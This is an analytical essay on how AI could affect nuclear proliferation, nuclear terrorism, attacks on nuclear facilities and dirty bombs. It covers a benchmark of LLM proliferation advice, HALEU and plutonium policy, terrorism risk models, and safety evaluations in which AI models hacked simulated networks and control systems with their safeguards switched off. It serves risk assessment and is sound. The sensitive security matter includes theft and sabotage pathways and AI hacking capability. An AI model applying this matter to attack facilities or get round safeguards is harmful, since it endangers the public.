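The largest number in the model depends on more governments deciding to seek nuclear weapons. AI might influence that decision too, if leaders or their staff ask a language model for advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 25 scenarios in which a state had to choose whether to pursue nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country, including Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and Iran, and asked every question five times. Each model advised against proliferation in 99% to 100% of its answers, and the choice of country made no significant difference.

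In separate crisis scenarios, where the state already had nuclear weapons, 8% to 23% of the models' answers recommended threatening or using them. The models' near-unanimous answers on proliferation therefore do not just reflect a general tendency to avoid discussing nuclear force.

This is slightly reassuring about opportunism, since the models would probably not advise a government to take an opportunity to build a weapon. But they could choose only between proliferation and non-proliferation, and could not recommend hedging, which many real governments have chosen. A leader who has already decided to build a weapon also has little reason to ask a model whether it is a good idea, and Jensen and colleagues did not test whether the models would help with the technical work.

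## Nuclear power for data centres

AI might also help nuclear weapons spread simply by using electricity, without anyone asking a model for advice. The argument has four links:

1. AI raises demand for electricity.
2. Some of that demand leads companies and governments to build nuclear reactors.
3. Reactors, and the plants that make their fuel, spread to more countries.
4. Some of these plants shorten the path to a weapon.

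AI uses more electricity every year, but it has added very little nuclear capacity so far. Most reactors would also bring their owners barely closer to a weapon. The argument that AI's demand for power raises proliferation risk is more convincing for certain fuels and the plants that make them.

### How much nuclear power AI is buying

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the IAEA, publishes the most widely used figures on data centres' electricity use. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and projects 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA's November 2026 outlook raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000 TWh, mostly because of AI, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026).

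According to an earlier IEA study, summarised in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, nuclear power met about 15% of data centres' demand. If it also met 15% of the growth to 2030, it would supply about 77 TWh more a year, or the output of ten large reactors. The world already has more than 400 reactors. Ten is probably an overestimate, because renewables meet nearly half of the growth in the study's projections, followed by gas and coal.

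Technology companies have signed large contracts for nuclear power, but few involve a new reactor that is close to running. Many of the firm contracts are for power from existing plants. Amazon, for example, agreed in 2025 to buy up to 1.9 gigawatts (GW) from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which has run since the 1980s. Such a deal may keep an old reactor open for longer, but it doesn't add a new one. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner wanted to restart.

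Small modular reactors produce up to about 300 megawatts each, and manufacturers hope to build them largely in factories. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that conditional agreements between data-centre operators and small-reactor projects grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. Supplying 45 GW would take at least 150 reactors. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, counts five small modular reactors in operation worldwide, after decades of development. The IEA study expected the first American ones after 2030.

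Some reactor projects are moving faster than sceptics predicted. In June 2026 the US Energy Department announced that a second advanced reactor had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. Reaching criticality is still a long way from supplying a data centre with power around the clock.

Most of these agreements are in the United States, which already has nuclear weapons, so the reactors would not bring a new country closer to having them. The effect on proliferation would come later, through exports. If American orders make small reactors cheap, manufacturers will try to sell them abroad, and some buyers may want to make their own fuel.

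### What a reactor adds to a country's options

A country that buys an ordinary power reactor and imports the fuel gets little help towards a weapon. The fresh fuel is too dilute to explode, and the roughly 200 kg of plutonium that a large reactor leaves in its used fuel each year cannot be used in a weapon without a reprocessing plant. The country does gain trained engineers and a reason to do nuclear research, which add somewhat to its nuclear latency.

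A reprocessing or enrichment plant adds much more proliferation risk than a reactor that runs on imported fuel. An enrichment plant big enough to supply one large reactor could instead produce enough highly enriched uranium for about twenty weapons a year. Ten more countries running reactors on imported fuel would therefore probably add less risk than one more country with its own enrichment plant, though they would add to the growing workload of IAEA inspectors.

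### High-assay low-enriched uranium

Many advanced reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235. More concentrated fuel lets designers make a reactor smaller or run it for longer without refuelling. HALEU has the most direct connection to data centres of all the materials in this chain, because Amazon has invested in X-energy and Google has a contract with Kairos Power, and both developers' reactors use it.

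Five specialists, including R. Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman and Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, warned in *Science* in 2024 that HALEU near the top of this range could be used in a weapon without further enrichment. The 20% limit had posed little risk while HALEU went mainly to research reactors, which need small amounts, but some planned power reactors would each hold enough for a weapon. They argued that if such reactors became common, countries could lawfully keep weapons-usable uranium, and the distinction between peaceful and military programmes would blur. They suggested limiting enrichment to roughly 10% to 12% and wanted the weapons laboratories to review the danger.

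Supporters of HALEU in industry and government reply that 20% is the internationally accepted limit, and that a weapon made from such dilute material would be so heavy and awkward that a state would have better options. Nobody is known to have built such a weapon. They also point out that American rules already require stronger security for HALEU than for ordinary reactor fuel, and that some HALEU comes in hard ceramic-coated particles that are difficult to process.

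Outsiders can't determine how practical a weapon made directly from HALEU would be, because the relevant calculations are Restricted Data. That is a good reason for the review that Kemp and Lyman wanted. But part of their case doesn't depend on those calculations. Enriching uranium to just under 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, compared with about 70% for ordinary reactor fuel. A state with centrifuges and a stock of HALEU at that level would therefore have only about a third as much work left as one starting from ordinary fuel.

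The IAEA's planning figures also change abruptly at 20% enrichment. A significant quantity is about 380 kg of uranium at 19.75%, which the agency counts as low enriched, but 125 kg at 20%. The physical difference between the two materials is negligible, so inspectors would have reason to watch large HALEU stocks more closely than the low-enriched category implies.

The United States has since moved towards producing more HALEU without lowering the enrichment limit. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Energy Department to release at least 20 tonnes of it for private reactor projects at the department's sites that would power AI and other infrastructure. In January 2026 the department awarded enrichment orders worth $2.7 billion, two thirds of it for HALEU.

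### Surplus plutonium and reprocessing

The United States discouraged civil reprocessing from the 1970s, after India's first nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. The government hoped its restraint would help persuade other countries not to start reprocessing. President Reagan lifted the domestic ban in 1981, but companies found reprocessing too expensive.

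The Trump administration has moved away from this policy. Another order in May 2025 largely stopped the disposal of surplus weapons plutonium, which the government had been diluting and burying in New Mexico. According to Department of Energy (2026), Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear began negotiations on 27 May 2026 over nearly 20 tonnes of this plutonium, which they might turn into reactor fuel or use in research. The New York Times, quoted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear Startups Are in “Advanced Negotiations” to Buy Cold War Plutonium* (2026), reported that this would be the first time the government had made weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies.

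Senator Ed Markey asked Trump to cancel the plan, saying the material would be enough for around 2,000 bombs (Alaska Native News, *Markey Demands Trump Cancel Plan to Give Private Companies Enough Plutonium*, 2026). His estimate is reasonable, since 19.7 tonnes is about 2,460 significant quantities. In September, three groups and a local resident demanded a public environmental review (nuclear-news, *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*, 2026).

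The Energy Department defends the plan as a way to turn an expensive liability into fuel. The companies would pay for the processing plants and would have to submit security and safeguards plans, and the department promises continuous monitoring and independent oversight. Lyman, quoted in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman* (Wilkins, 2025), said he would worry less about the plan if he could trust the government to impose the right standards. The plan may also be impractical. Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, notes that the United States has no reactors of the type that normally uses plutonium fuel. The country abandoned a half-built plant for making such fuel in 2018 after its cost soared.

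None of this gives another state plutonium. The direct risk is theft, and the indirect risk is that Washington will find it harder to ask other governments not to reprocess. South Korea is the obvious case because it has a large reactor fleet and a growing store of used fuel, and some of its politicians openly favour nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Washington is already open to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing.

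### The Saudi agreement

American law requires a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before companies can export reactors or their fuel. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement, which American officials at the time called the gold standard. Saudi Arabia refused to do the same, and negotiated on and off for more than a decade before signing an agreement with the United States in July 2026.

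The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement would last 30 years and let American companies build Saudi reactors. An enrichment plant could follow if a two-year joint study found it commercially viable. The Washington Examiner's *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026) notes that Trump insisted there would be no enrichment on Saudi soil, although the text allows it. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the agreement will come into force in December 2026, but says the Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, could make it hard to carry out.

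Critics object at least as much to the inspection terms. The Saudi deal does not require an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information about a country's nuclear work and access to undeclared sites if it finds evidence of secret activity. CFR's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* reports that 144 states have signed one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), a substitute agreement gives inspectors extra access only at sites where the two countries work together.

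This is a serious gap if Kemp is right that a secret centrifuge plant can be small. A Saudi government that wanted a weapon would be unlikely to make HEU in a plant full of American engineers. It could learn from that plant and build another elsewhere, where the substitute agreement would not apply.

The best defence of the deal is that the alternatives might be worse. David Albright, a physicist who tracks nuclear programmes, thinks American involvement could be better than a Saudi programme with a partner such as Pakistan, because it would give Washington leverage. JINSA's *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race* counters that the deal might set off a chain of imitators. The Emirati agreement allows the UAE to seek new terms if a neighbour gets better ones. Albright's argument supports making a deal, but not leaving the Additional Protocol out of it.

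### AI-written licensing documents

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that demand from AI companies also endangers the regulation of nuclear power. Politicians have shortened licensing deadlines and weakened the regulator's independence, and companies have started using language models to draft safety documents. They think these documents exist to make engineers reason about why a plant is safe, and that having a model write them removes that reasoning. They also warn that giving models sensitive nuclear data creates a new proliferation risk. Both support nuclear energy. Guerra says in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that "it's safe because we make it safe". The institute wants a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting.

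Those who favour speed reply that much of the paperwork is routine and that engineers still check it. The Energy Department wants AI to help halve the time it takes to deploy a reactor, while keeping people in the process. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, by fissionstack, describes one trial in which the department and its partners used an AI system to produce 208 pages of licensing text in a day, which would normally take a human team four to six weeks.

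The trial is less alarming than it sounds because the system converted an existing safety analysis into the format of a licence application, so people had already done much of the reasoning that Guerra and Khlaaf want to protect. It is also less impressive than it sounds, since it saved about a month in a process that usually takes years. A ban on all such uses seems excessive, particularly as models have become more accurate since the 2024 research that the institute cites. But a reviewer with a short deadline may miss an error in a fluent draft, especially if the regulator is under political pressure to approve the application.

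Most of this concerns accidents, and a badly licensed reactor does not bring anyone closer to a bomb. The proliferation risk depends on which documents companies put into AI models. Safety papers for an ordinary reactor contain little that would help a weapons programme, and the American regulator already publishes many of them. Design files for an enrichment or reprocessing plant are far more sensitive, and a company that put them into a poorly secured commercial model could expose the technology that export controls protect.

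### Cause or justification

David D'Amato, a lawyer, argues in CounterPunch's *AI and Nuclear Proliferation* that enthusiasm for AI gives governments "the perfect cover" to build enrichment and reprocessing plants. He names no government that has done so. Saudi Arabia, the most likely candidate, has said since 2011 that it would match Iran's nuclear capabilities, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage* points out. It first said this more than a decade before the data-centre boom. The Saudi government says it wants nuclear power to meet growing energy needs and diversify its economy.

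Much of the wider nuclear revival has other causes. The IEA raised its forecast for nuclear power in November 2026, and World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) attributes this mainly to energy disruption from the war in the Middle East. The Energy Department justifies its plutonium plan on the grounds of fuel supply and disposal costs, although OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has backed Oklo and used to chair it.

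The case for AI as a cause is strongest for HALEU, because technology companies are paying for reactors that need it and a presidential order cites AI as a reason to supply it. But Congress set up the American HALEU programme in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, so AI has probably added money and urgency to an existing policy.

Data centre demand could become a more important justification for enrichment abroad. Enrichment is rarely worth the cost for a country with one or two reactors, since it can buy fuel more cheaply. A forecast of a dozen reactors for data centres would make a national enrichment plant look more reasonable, and the joint study of Saudi enrichment has to consider commercial viability. But a country can power data centres with reactors that run on imported fuel. The UAE, for example, has four large reactors, ambitious plans for AI data centres and an Additional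 Protocol, but no enrichment plant.

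## Nuclear terrorism and the security of nuclear facilities

A plant that handles HEU or separated plutonium is a risk even in a country that does not want nuclear weapons, because somebody might steal from it. With enough stolen material, a terrorist group could try to build an improvised nuclear device, a crude nuclear explosive that only has to work once. The group would need five things:

- Intent: its leaders must want a nuclear explosion enough to spend scarce people and money on it.
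- Material: it must steal or buy enough HEU or plutonium.
- A capable team: it needs people who can design and make the device.
- Time: the work would probably take months.
- Secrecy: nobody must inform on the group or notice it during those months.

AI could most directly help a terrorist group's technical team. With that help, a smaller or less skilled team might be enough, and a smaller team would mean fewer people who could reveal the plot. AI might also help plan a theft of nuclear material.

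### What groups have tried

Few groups have attempted nuclear terrorism. The Belfer Center's *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* names al-Qaeda, groups from the North Caucasus and the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Aum had about $1 billion and its own chemical weapons factory, yet the authorities gave it little attention before its nerve gas attack, so a large group can stay unnoticed for years.

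The evidence on how seriously al-Qaeda pursued nuclear weapons is mixed. Osama bin Laden called getting weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and in August 2001 he met two Pakistani nuclear scientists. The 9/11 Commission concluded that al-Qaeda had sought nuclear weapons for at least ten years. But a computer the group left behind in Afghanistan showed a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly crude chemical ones, and the two scientists were experts in processing nuclear material, not in designing weapons.

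In November 2007 armed men broke into Pelindaba, the South African research centre that stored highly enriched uranium from the country's dismantled nuclear weapons. They shot a member of staff and escaped without taking any nuclear material. The break-in is evidence that intruders can get into such a site. Nobody has established what the men wanted, so it is weak evidence that terrorists were after uranium.

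Smugglers have handled weapons-usable material. By 2009 the IAEA's database listed 18 trafficking incidents involving HEU or plutonium. In one, police in Georgia arrested a Russian in 2006 with about 100 grams of HEU, which he offered as a sample of a larger stock. Known HEU thefts over roughly a decade totaled less than 16 pounds (about 7 kg), at most about a quarter of a significant quantity. However, none of the owners in the 18 cases had reported the material missing, so other thefts may have gone unnoticed.

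### Could a terrorist group build a bomb?

Wier and Bunn conclude in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006) that a nuclear attack would be among the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but potentially within the abilities of a sophisticated one. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (not the Allison of Allison and Herzog) agrees in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009). The best-known sceptic, the political scientist John Mueller, argues in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that so many things would have to go right that success is extremely unlikely.

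Analysts disagree about intent partly because they give different weight to words and actions. Graham Allison relies on al-Qaeda's statements and its record of attacks that few people had thought possible, while Mueller points to its tiny budget and its preference for weapons it already understood. The budget is better evidence of what al-Qaeda was doing in 2001, but it cannot show what a richer or more patient group would do.

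Mueller thinks an armed theft of nuclear material would set off an immediate chase, while a quiet one would depend on bribed insiders and brokers who could betray the terrorist group. Graham Allison replies that in the documented cases the owners had not noticed the material was missing, so there might be no chase. This is a good answer for small amounts, but a group that collected many small amounts would have to deal with more sellers, and each deal would be another chance for betrayal or a police sting.

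The sharpest disagreement is about building the device. Mueller quotes two Swiss government physicists who thought the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group." Graham Allison quotes American weapon designers who thought it would be easy once somebody had the material. He adds that when Senator Joe Biden asked whether the American weapons laboratories could make a crude device, they built one from commercially available parts. But those laboratories employ the most experienced weapon designers in the country, so their success is weak evidence that a terrorist group could do the same.

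The experts also have different groups in mind. One of Mueller's experts, a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos, describes people working in isolation with few tools and unreliable electricity. Wier and Bunn describe a well-organised group. In *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2008) cites a published scenario in which 19 people work for about a year, and thinks some crude devices would take less. Both sides could be right about the groups they describe, but that doesn't settle how many of the more capable groups exist.

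Delivery is probably the weakest part of Mueller's case. Graham Allison compares it to smuggling drugs, of which the authorities catch only a small share. A group with one device cannot practise or absorb losses as drug smugglers do, but even a fairly high chance of losing the device would not make an attack vanishingly unlikely.

### Multiplying the steps

Mueller lists 20 barriers and supposes that a group has a 50% chance of passing each. Its overall chance is then

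$$0.5^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or slightly less than one in a million. With a one-in-three chance at each barrier, it falls to about one in 3.5 billion.

The number of barriers matters as much as the odds at each. If an analyst combined Mueller's 20 barriers into 10 broader ones and still gave a group a 50% chance at each, its chance of success would be about one in a thousand. Graham Allison objects that some of Mueller's steps are unnecessary and that a group would complete others before it tried to get material. If eight steps dropped out, the chance would be one in 4,096. But leaving out the early steps partly changes the question, because a group that has already recruited its team has better odds than one that has just decided to try, and some groups will fail to recruit a team.

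If 5 of the 20 steps depend mainly on knowledge and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 90%, the overall chance rises by a factor of 1.8⁵, or about 19, to one in 55,000. It remains very small because the group still has even odds at each of the other 15 steps.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which they probably aren't. A group with good leaders, money and discipline is likely to do better at every step. Suppose one group in ten is capable, with a 90% chance of success at each step, and the other nine have about a 46% chance. The average chance at each step, across all groups, is still 50%. But the average chance of completing all 20 steps is now about one in 82, and nearly all of it comes from the capable groups.

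| Assumptions (all invented) | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 20 independent steps at 50% | 1 in 1,050,000 |
| The same, with AI raising 5 steps to 90% | 1 in 55,000 |
| One capable group in ten | 1 in 82 |
| The same, with AI raising the capable groups' 5 steps to 99% | 1 in 51 |

In the last case, AI increases the danger by about 60% instead of nineteenfold, because capable groups already had most of the knowledge. AI would help weak groups more, but the other 15 steps would still stop them. If the risk comes from a few capable groups, advice on weapon design adds less to it than their recruitment, money and access to material.

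### What twenty quiet years say about the forecasts

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) uses fewer, broader steps. In one example, two groups each have a 30% chance per year of trying to get nuclear material. An attempt has about a 20% chance of succeeding, averaged over theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, the black market and supply by a state. A group that gets material has a 40% chance of making a working device, and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Each attempt has a 5.6% chance (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7) of ending in a nuclear explosion. The two groups together make an average of 0.6 attempts a year, so the risk is about 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years.

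If AI raised the chance of making a working device from 40% to 60%, the ten-year risk would rise to 41%. If it instead made theft 50% more likely to succeed, the risk would be 37%. Bunn's starting odds are much higher than Mueller's, so a moderate improvement from AI adds far more to the absolute risk under Bunn's estimates.

About twenty years have passed since most of these estimates were made, and no nuclear terrorist attack has occurred. The table shows how likely that outcome was under each estimate, assuming the risk stayed constant.

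| Estimate | Risk of an attack | Chance of none by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Garwin, 2007 | 20% a year | 1.4% |
| Graham Allison, 2004 | just over 50% in ten years | about 22% |
| Bunn's example, 2006 | 29% in ten years | about 50% |
| Jeffrey Lewis, 2007 | about 2% a year | about 68% |
| Mueller, 2010 | under one in a million per attempt | almost 100% |

Lewis, an arms control specialist writing on Arms Control Wonk (2007), thought Garwin's figure was about ten times too high because fissile material is so hard to get. Someone who found the two figures equally plausible in 2007 should now favour Lewis's by nearly 50 to 1. The years without an attack favour Mueller's estimate over Bunn's by only about two to one, which is too little to settle that dispute. They are also an imperfect test of Graham Allison's estimate, which he said applied if governments did no more than they were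 already doing. Governments have since spent billions of dollars on nuclear security.

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, note that published estimates of the risk differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, and argue that no meaningful number exists. Their comparison treats the highest and lowest estimates as annual risks, although Mueller's is per attempt and Graham Allison's is per decade. Correcting this barely narrows the gap. They recommend using risk models to find out where experts disagree. The main disagreements here are over how many capable groups exist and how easily they could get nuclear material.

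The disagreement about the probability of nuclear terrorism matters even though an attack would be so severe. Graham Allison argues that the consequences would be so terrible that it hardly matters whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so a 1% risk over ten years means an expected loss of $40 billion. But if an attempt has a one in a million chance of success, as Mueller estimates, its expected cost is only $4 million, which would not justify much new spending.

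### Theft, sabotage and the 2025 workshops

In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, held workshops on whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. They chose these subjects partly because experts could discuss them without revealing weapon secrets. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports the Vienna Center's conclusions, and *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) summarises the industry's.

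The workshops concentrated on theft of Category I material, which needs the strictest protection under the international convention on physical protection. The category starts at 2 kg of plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, if the material has not been irradiated in a reactor. These amounts are a quarter and a fifth, respectively, of the IAEA's significant quantities, which are the amounts it counts as enough for a weapon, so the strictest rules apply well before a store holds that much.

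Facilities rely on layered defence, meaning several independent physical and computer barriers, so that no single failure lets an attacker through. They also follow a graded approach, which gives the most dangerous material the strongest protection. As with Mueller's steps, the attacker's chances of getting past each layer can be multiplied together only if the layers are independent. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts would together let through one in a thousand. An insider whose job already takes them past two of the layers would have a one-in-ten chance of success.

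Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and building skills, and carrying it out. The experts generally agreed that AI would help most before the attack itself, because language models can quickly combine large amounts of public information that few people would have the time or training to read. Models might also help attackers deceive or recruit staff. But attackers would probably still have to physically enter the most dangerous sites, where they would face guards and locked barriers.

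Some of the experts doubted how much of this was new, since older software could already sift large amounts of data. The Frontier Model Forum likewise calls AI a possible "accelerant" of existing threats and does not expect it to create entirely new ones. Nobody at the workshops measured uplift, so these are expert opinions. The doubts may have become less persuasive since 2025, because current AI agents can carry out long research tasks and draw conclusions from what they find, which search tools cannot do.

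AI help with planning may matter more for sabotage than for theft. A group that steals uranium still has to hide it, build a device and deliver it, while a successful saboteur releases radioactive material at the plant itself. Sabotage therefore avoids most of Mueller's barriers, but the attackers would have to defeat the plant's safety systems as well as its security.

### AI and computer attacks on nuclear facilities

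AI hacking improved rapidly after the workshops. In December 2026, the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Earlier tests contained a planted way in for the model to find, but this one did not. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

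The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

The simulated network was also an office network. Nuclear plants commonly keep critical control systems separate from such networks, so the result does not show that AI could reach those systems, let alone cause a release of radiation. A break-in to an office network could still expose documents about the plant or its staff, the kind of information the workshop experts worried about.

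Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries, which no earlier model had done. This suggests that control systems are not especially resistant to AI once an attacker can reach them, so their security depends heavily on separating them from outside networks. Even so, Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, reached machines that were not connected to the internet. Experts generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which had far more resources than a terrorist group.

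In July 2025 the US Energy Department confirmed that hackers had used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into some of its systems, including at the NNSA, its nuclear weapons agency. The department said very few systems were affected. There is no public evidence that the hackers reached weapons or nuclear material, or that AI played an important role.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects more cyberattacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, NCSC head Richard Horne warned in November 2026 that AI lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in actual exploitation. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Nuclear operators can use the same AI models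 to find and repair their own flaws, but they may be slow to do so because changes to a plant's control systems usually need careful testing.

### Who should defend against this

Case Lackner and Kara want nuclear operators to:

- control sensitive data more carefully,
- consider safety, physical security and computer security together,
- prepare for attackers who use AI agents,
- check suppliers more closely, and
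- train staff to recognise AI-written deception and attempts to recruit insiders.

They also want regular, informal contact between AI developers and nuclear security specialists, because few people understand both fields.

They expect most of the responsibility to fall on the nuclear side. This conclusion suits the AI companies, whose forum funded the workshops, but there is a good reason for it, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models were only 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and later tests found a smaller gap. A facility that relied on AI companies to block dangerous requests might have less than a year's protection, though the institute cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the latest jumps in ability.

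Withholding licensing papers and environmental reviews to keep information from AI models would make it harder for residents and independent experts to check whether a plant is safe. Operators could also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing facts, and documents that are already public are hard to withdraw. Restricting details of security arrangements would make more sense than closing the whole licensing record.

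Protecting or removing nuclear material works whether or not attackers use AI. Bunn supposes that better security halves the success rate of thefts, makes black-market purchases 40% less likely to succeed and discourages a fifth of attempts. By his formula, the ten-year risk of nuclear terrorism then falls from 29% to about 14%. If AI also raised the chance of making a working device from 40% to 60%, the risk would be about 20%, still well below the original 29%.

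Bunn overestimates the benefit of better counterterrorism because of an arithmetic error. He assumes that it would remove a fifth of terrorist groups and cut the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%, and he reports that the ten-year risk of nuclear terrorism would fall to 9.4%. But he applies the 40% cut to the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% risk per attempt. The correct result is about 15%, so in his example better counterterrorism and better security at nuclear sites reduce the risk by almost the same amount.

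## Dirty bombs

A group that cannot get fissile material might still get other radioactive material, because hospitals, factories and laboratories around the world use it. A dirty bomb would spread such material to cause contamination, expense and fear, though its radiation would probably kill few people, if any. Nobody has detonated one in an attack.

A radioactive source hidden in a public place harms people who spend time near it. Unlike a dirty bomb, it contaminates nothing while it stays sealed, so the danger ends once someone finds and removes it.

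### The Goiânia accident

The best evidence on the consequences of a dirty bomb comes from an accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in September 1987. Scavengers took a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic, and it ended up broken open in a scrapyard. People who did not know what it was handled the contents and shared them with relatives and friends. About two weeks passed before anyone recognised the danger.

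Four people died and 28 suffered radiation burns, according to the IAEA's *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988). Workers demolished seven homes and several other buildings, removed topsoil from large areas, and produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste. The authorities isolated patients and screened residents at a stadium (IAEA Bulletin, 1988). They checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated, about one in 450. Most of the demand on the city's emergency services therefore came from uncontaminated people.

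An attack could cause fewer radiation deaths than the Goiânia accident but cost more to clean up. The people who died at Goiânia had been in close contact with the material before anyone knew what it was, whereas an explosion would bring emergency services at once. But a contaminated business district could cost much more to clean than a few streets of houses. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Security of Radioactive Materials* that a 2019 hospital accident involving a small quantity of material led to $150 million in clean-up and other costs for one building.

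According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) assumed in 2019 that a large dirty bomb would cause up to $30 billion in damage and clean-up costs, and about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation. The 2011 Fukushima reactor accident is a precedent for such deaths. Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the disruption that followed the accident, and only one to radiation. The death toll from a dirty bomb might therefore depend more on how officials and the public responded than on the device.

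### Known plots

Radiological plots have been rare and mostly unsuccessful. In 1995 Chechen separatists left a container of radioactive material in a Moscow park and told journalists where to find it. The United States arrested José Padilla in 2002 and accused him of planning a dirty bomb, but a jury convicted him in 2007 on charges that did not mention one. A British court jailed Dhiren Barot for life in 2006. He had written plans that included a dirty bomb, but he had no radioactive material for it.

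*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) cites a database of plots by non-state actors. The database lists 42 radiological plots in which somebody apparently meant to release material, compared with 387 chemical and 89 biological ones. Only three of the 42 led to any use of radioactive material, and the worst caused 50 casualties.

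### Why AI might change little

The argument that AI makes little difference rests on the weapon's simplicity. David Trimble of GAO, quoted by Carrier Management (2014), called a dirty bomb "simple and crude". If building one takes little knowledge, a lack of knowledge rarely stops an attack. The attacker is more likely to fail to get a strong radioactive source, be injured by it, or lose interest. AI cannot supply a source, and good advice might make handling one less dangerous but not safe.

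Intent may be the most important of these limits. A dirty bomb is a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to kill people, which may explain why radiological plots are so much rarer than chemical ones. Intent can change, though. HSToday reports that officials at the NNSA, which helps protect high-risk sources, told GAO that adversaries were becoming more interested in dirty bombs. The officials' programme exists to counter that threat, and the public has little evidence to check their judgement against.

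### Why a little help might matter more

The low barrier to attempting a dirty bomb can also be a reason to worry more about AI assistance. Hardly anyone could build a nuclear weapon even with excellent advice, but many more people could plausibly attempt a dirty bomb. Slightly improving each of their chances could add more attacks than greatly improving the chances of a few nuclear terrorists.

Whether it would also add more harm depends on how many people try. The table uses GAO's figure of $30 billion for a dirty bomb and Bunn's figure of $4 trillion for a nuclear attack, but the other inputs are invented.

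| | Attempts in ten years | Rise in chance of success due to AI | Extra attacks expected | Extra cost expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear device | 5 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.005 | $20 billion |
| Dirty bomb, many attempts | 500 | 1 percentage point | 5 | $150 billion |
| Dirty bomb, few attempts | 20 | 1 percentage point | 0.2 | $6 billion |

With these inputs, AI's effect on dirty bombs costs more than its effect on nuclear terrorism only if there are more than about 67 attempts a decade. The database lists 42 plots in total. It cannot include undiscovered plots, and AI might encourage people to try who otherwise would not, but the record so far looks much closer to the last row than to the one above it.

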